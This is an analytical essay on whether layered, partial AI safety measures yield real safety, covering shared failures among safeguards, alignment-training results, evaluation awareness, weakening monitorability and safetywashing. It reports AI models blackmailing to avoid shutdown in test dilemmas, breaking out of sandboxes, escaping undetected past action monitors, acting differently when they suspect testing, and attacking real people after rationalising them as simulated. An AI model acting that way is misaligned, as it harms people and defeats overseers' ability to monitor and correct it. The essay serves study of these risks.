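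A company reveals much more about its priorities by obeying a condition it published in advance, at a time when doing so is inconvenient, than by choosing a convenient time to be careful. OpenAI's framework may have worked this way in August, when the evidence about Astra came in just before a major release. Anthropic's November delay may have been sincere, but the company set the standard itself and did not say in advance what would meet it.

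Lost revenue is a poor measure of how much a company has improved safety. If Anthropic waited two weeks before using each new model in its research, it would probably lose less revenue than if it held back its products, yet the wait could do more to slow AI self-improvement. A company that wanted to look responsible would choose sacrifices that are easy to see, such as delaying a product. The most useful sacrifices may be internal, such as setting aside computing power for monitors or limiting which models researchers can use, and outsiders will learn about those only from someone with access.

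Anthropic's next pre-training run will be a good test of whether it puts safety before speed, because the company has said it would delay the run past January if necessary. If it publishes the alignment and security standard it set in November, and lets METR report before training starts whether the model and its protections meet that standard, outsiders will be able to judge what the delay achieved as well as how long it lasted.

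## Whether partial safety measures add up to safety

Frontier developers have no reliable solution to the main safety problems, so nearly everything they do about them is a partial measure. A monitor catches some bad behaviour, better training makes some of it rarer, and a short delay in training gives developers a little more time.

A partial safety measure, such as a monitor that catches nine break-ins out of ten, still prevents those nine, and researchers can learn from them what they need to fix. A developer can also use several measures together, so that one catches what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth, and it works very well if the measures fail on different occasions but badly if they fail together.

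### Five safeguards

Suppose a developer protects an AI agent with five safeguards: training against harmful behaviour, a filter on the agent's instructions, a monitor that reads its reasoning, another that checks its actions, and a restricted computing environment. Each misses one dangerous action in ten. If the misses are independent, all five miss the same action with probability

$$0.1^5=0.00001,$$

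or one in 100,000.

Now suppose that 5% of dangerous actions have something in common that defeats all five safeguards. This is a common-cause failure, in which one flaw defeats several safeguards at once. If $c$ is the share of such actions, and each of $n$ safeguards independently misses any other dangerous action with probability $q$, the chance that all of them miss is

$$c+(1-c)\,q^{\,n}.$$

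$q$ has to be about 0.053 for each safeguard to still miss one action in ten overall. Together, the safeguards then miss almost exactly 5% of actions. That is 5,000 times as many as independent safeguards would miss, and half as many as one safeguard would miss alone.

A sixth safeguard with the same flaw would make almost no difference. Cutting the shared failures from 5% to 1% would reduce misses by 80%, so a developer in this position should look for the shared flaw before adding more safeguards.

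Testing the safeguards separately can't reveal shared failures, because each safeguard misses one action in ten whether or not the failures are shared. The developer has to run the same planted actions through all five. Out of 1,000 such actions, about 50 would get through if a shared flaw let 5% past every safeguard, and probably none would if the failures were independent. To have a 95% chance of seeing a rarer shared failure that affects one action in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 planted actions, and those would have to resemble what a misaligned model would do.

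### Whether alignment methods fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to alignment research. They examine how far seven representative alignment techniques share seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a real chance of failing to keep people safe. If every technique had the same failure modes, using several would give no more protection than using one. Such a comparison can show shared weaknesses, but not how often the techniques would fail together in practice.

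Two safety methods can look very different and still share a weakness. In AI debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner. Like training on human feedback, debate can fail if people find a false answer more persuasive than the true one. Reading a model's aims from its network would not depend on persuading anyone, so even a fairly unreliable version might add more to human feedback than a good version of debate would. Research funders who compared methods only by their individual success rates would miss this.

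Safeguards can also depend on one another in ways that their designers overlook. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers during cybersecurity tests. Testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do. A misconfiguration in another company's test environment connected the models to the internet, and their alignment training did not stop them from using it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

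The false assumption that the environment was closed links these failures. The testers thought this made it safe to switch off the cyber safeguards, and they had told the models that they were in a simulation. When the environment turned out to be open, the safeguards were already off, and the models could use what they had been told to dismiss signs that their targets were real.

UK AISI found a similar problem when it investigated the GitHub incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated versions of the original test, the model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this belief. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

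The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, although the problem was worst in Mythos 5. A developer that uses a rival's model as a monitor therefore can't assume that its own model and the monitor will fail independently, because similar training may have produced the same flaws in both.

### How far alignment training carries over

Alignment training would be a much better safeguard if its effects reliably carried over to situations that developers hadn't thought of. The best evidence that this can happen comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study. The study mainly used two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and tested them with fictional dilemmas that gave the model a tempting chance to misbehave. In one, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In others, it could sabotage research or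 frame someone for a crime.

The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. This cut the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this training it fell to about 1%.

They then tried training examples much less like the test, in which a person, not the AI, faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. Three million tokens of this training worked as well as 85 million tokens of the training that resembled the test. It also improved results on a separate automated audit, which the earlier training had not done.

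The misbehaviour rate depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate was 19%, close to where it had started.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The effects of this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning. Similarly, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training can adopt different values if they were first trained on documents describing different values. Evidently, a model given only examples of good behaviour can interpret them in several ways.

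OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported much less encouraging results from training on documents about aligned and misaligned AI from another group's study. Documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests of chatbots and agents, it made little difference which set of documents the model was trained on.

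Both results could be right, because the two companies used different models and documents, and Kutasov and colleagues found that small changes in quality can have large effects. Training OpenAI's model on Anthropic's documents would show how much of the difference in results comes from the documents.

Even within Anthropic, the general view is less optimistic than the best experimental results suggest. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These findings are compatible with those of Kutasov and colleagues, who reported the methods that had worked surprisingly well, whereas Lindsey described what often happens. But a developer training a new model can't yet be sure which result it will get. Anthropic had already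 put methods like those Kutasov and colleagues reported into its safety training when Mythos 5 attacked a real software developer on GitHub.

### Better scores on less trustworthy tests

In one company test, Anthropic's newer models stayed within a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, far more reliably than Mythos 5. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted how often models used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did this in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

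This would be very good news if Mythos 5.2 behaved the same way outside tests, but it often notices that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's separate automated audits of the model, in which an investigator used interpretability tools to look for signs of this awareness inside the network. In 43% of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for the earlier Opus 5. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in one of UK AISI's own tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

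cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The answer could make a huge difference. Suppose a test finds misbehaviour in 3% of runs, and that the model behaves well in another 43% only because it thinks it is in a test. Then the true rate is 46%. If it would have behaved in those 43% much as it did in the other runs, the true rate is only about 5%.

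A model can also behave worse because it recognises a test. Mythos 5 attacked people partly because it had persuaded itself that they were simulated, so a test might overstate how often it would attack people it believed were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. That seems right, since a model that wrongly believes real people are simulated can hurt them just as badly.

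XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. Two earlier models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, didn't spontaneously try to sabotage safety research in UK AISI's tests, but UK AISI couldn't rule out that they knew they were being tested.

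A perfect score on alignment tests can be misleading. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but that the rate rose to about 8% when researchers partly suppressed the model's internal sense that it was being tested. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling its blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues report that it almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did. They warn that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

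### Losing a monitor while gaining alignment

Developers would need monitors less if they could trust these tests, but monitors are getting weaker too. In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used interviews with 25 experts to work out how oversight might deteriorate. Taylor and colleagues then tracked the warning signs in new models and reported in December that some were appearing faster than they had expected.

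UK AISI tested how well models solve mathematics problems without writing down their reasoning, rating each problem by how long a strong student competitor would need. The hardest problems earlier models could solve were rated at about six minutes. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning could therefore miss much more of Astra's thinking than of earlier models'.

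In another experiment, UK AISI instructed models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape.

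That experiment combined two partial measures, the model's own refusals and an outside monitor, which together stopped most escapes. The test setup was also weaker than a real one should be, because UK AISI used a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off and gave the monitor only part of the evidence. The monitor caught nearly all attempts that required the most complicated actions. But a model determined to escape would not refuse to try, so the 45% is a better guide to the danger that worries people most. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, though it sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

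Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes models that may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. Whether people are better off depends on which change is larger. If a model attempts something dangerous once in 1,000 tasks and its monitor misses a tenth of those attempts, one task in 10,000 includes an undetected attempt. If the model's successor makes half as many attempts but the monitor misses 30% of them, undetected attempts rise by half.

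OpenAI released Astra despite knowing that this balance had shifted. Micah Carroll, who leads the company's preparations for recursive self-improvement, called the model "an important decrease in monitorability", according to The Stack, a technology news site. He wanted developers to agree on limits for monitorability to avoid a race to the bottom. Pachocki had said that Astra was significantly better aligned than its predecessor, so OpenAI could argue that the model was safer overall. To check that argument, outsiders would need to know how often Astra misbehaves in ordinary use and how much of that misbehavior OpenAI's monitors miss.

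### The argument that safety work makes AI more dangerous

Some critics think partial measures are worse than nothing. Tamlyn Hunt, who works on philosophy and neuroscience, argues this in *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, a Scientific American opinion essay from around the start of 2024. Hunt accepts Yampolskiy's view that perfect control is impossible and argues that a superintelligence would find any hole in an imperfect safeguard. Hunt concludes that safety research and regulation enable "irresponsible development" because they let people believe that someone will find a real solution in time. Hunt wants development to stop worldwide while people debate what to do.

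When Hunt put this to Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, Leike replied that nothing in the real world is perfect but some things are good enough. He said that what counts as good enough depends on how the technology develops. Even Yampolskiy was less pessimistic than Hunt. He thought research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, whereas Hunt thought an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely.

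Raising the chance of safety from 1% to 2% would be enormously valuable if it didn't also lead people to build dangerous AI faster. Suppose each new model carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a safeguard cuts this to 8%. If the safeguard makes companies so confident that they build two models instead of one, the total risk rises to about 15%. The safeguard increases total risk if it leads companies to build over about 26% more models.

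Hunt's argument also relies on AI becoming superintelligent almost overnight, leaving no time to learn from a failed safeguard. The essay even suggested that this might already have happened inside OpenAI in November 2023. That had not happened, and imperfect tests and monitors have since uncovered many problems in models too weak to take over. Hunt may still be right about the final step to superintelligence if it is as sudden as Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

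Other critics object to technical safety jobs at AI companies, a dispute that has gone on for years on forums where safety researchers discuss their careers. They argue that a safety team makes a company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers and resist strict regulation, and that the company may then ignore the team when its advice is expensive. They also point out that engineers in other industries first decide what a machine is for, who will use it and where, while AI developers sell general-purpose systems for almost any use and ask their safety staff to make those systems safe afterwards.

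People who defend safety jobs at AI companies argue that a company without a safety team would be more dangerous. Safety researchers can influence the colleagues they see every day, learn what the company is doing and warn the public if it becomes reckless. That benefit depends on whether they are willing to speak up even when it could hurt them personally. Leike and Coxon did, but nobody knows how many others decided not to.

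Critics also worry that a company which discovers a serious problem will patch the symptom and carry on. Anthropic did something like this when it trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling its blackmail test, but its researchers found that the patch didn't generalize well, and the company did not train later models that way. Patches are adequate for many engineering problems. They are dangerous when a company mistakes one for a full solution, which could easily happen if the patch improved results on the only test the company was using.

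### Safety work that mainly improves capability

A company can also present ordinary progress in capability as safety progress, which researchers call safetywashing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how common this could be. For each of dozens of language models, the researchers combined scores on general tests, such as reasoning and knowledge, into one measure of capability. They then checked how closely the models' scores on safety benchmarks correlated with that measure.

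Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. TruthfulQA, for example, consists of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, so a model that knows more tends to score higher even if nobody has made it more honest. Other benchmarks had little relation to capability, and on some, such as those for dangerous knowledge, more capable models scored worse. Ren and colleagues therefore wanted safety researchers to concentrate on properties that don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

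Their results show how a company could mislead people, but they don't show that any particular company meant to. They also come from models that are more than two years old, and developers have since shifted many of their safety tests from multiple-choice questions to tasks for agents with tools. But if a model passes more safety tests than its predecessor, its developer still has to show that the improvement isn't just a result of greater ability, including the ability to recognise tests.

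A safety improvement can be real even if it also makes the product more useful, as fixing reward hacking would. It does net harm only if it adds more danger by speeding up dangerous development than it removes. Nobody has measured this well for the industry as a whole.

Automated safety research makes careful measurement more urgent. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on other models. It tackled ten kinds of failure, such as privacy violations, one at a time, and for each it found fixes that improved the chosen benchmarks without making the models less capable. These gains were therefore not safetywashing in Ren and colleagues' sense, but the fixes could still be as narrow as Anthropic's training against blackmail. Anthropic also says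 that success in alignment research is extremely hard to measure. Claude could produce far more of these fixes than people could check for wider effects.

### When a partial measure helps

A safeguard is much more useful if people know what it can't do. UK AISI says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. The public learns almost nothing from a statement like "We monitor our agents." A developer would be more informative if it said that its monitor caught 90% of 2,000 planted sabotage attempts by its current model, and that it hadn't tested the monitor on anything more capable. Such a result should also have an expiry date, because a limit measured on a model that had to write out its reasoning to solve a seven-minute problem could be badly out of date for Astra.

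Developers should also choose safeguards that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. If two monitors read the same written reasoning, both will miss whatever the model doesn't write down. Lindsey recommends adding white-box monitoring, which inspects a model's internal activity and might catch some of what those monitors miss. Cutting off an agent's internet access doesn't rely on the agent's reasoning or values, though someone must configure the network correctly. Developers can look for remaining shared weaknesses by having outsiders attack the whole set of safeguards, rather than testing each one separately.

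The hardest condition to meet is setting a rule in advance for what will happen if a safeguard proves inadequate. UK AISI faced this kind of decision in its own work after the GitHub incident. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and named three changes to make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designed the tests and their environments. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it had made these changes by the end of September and could resume most of its evaluations.

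UK AISI was still judging its own work, but it had published specific conditions that others could compare with its actions. OpenAI promised only that it would resume training when it was confident in its new safeguards. But a government institute loses no customers when it stops testing, so it can more easily be strict than a company competing with other developers.

Carroll's proposal for shared limits on monitorability could lead to a similar rule for developers. They might agree, for example, not to give a model access to their research systems if their monitors missed more than 2% of planted sabotage. If the monitors missed 6% with a new model, it would not get access until someone improved them, however well it scored on alignment tests. To stop companies from training their models to pass, outside evaluators would have to keep some of the planted cases secret and replace them regularly.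 The developers would also have to agree that meeting the 2% limit allowed access for now but did not prove the model was safe.
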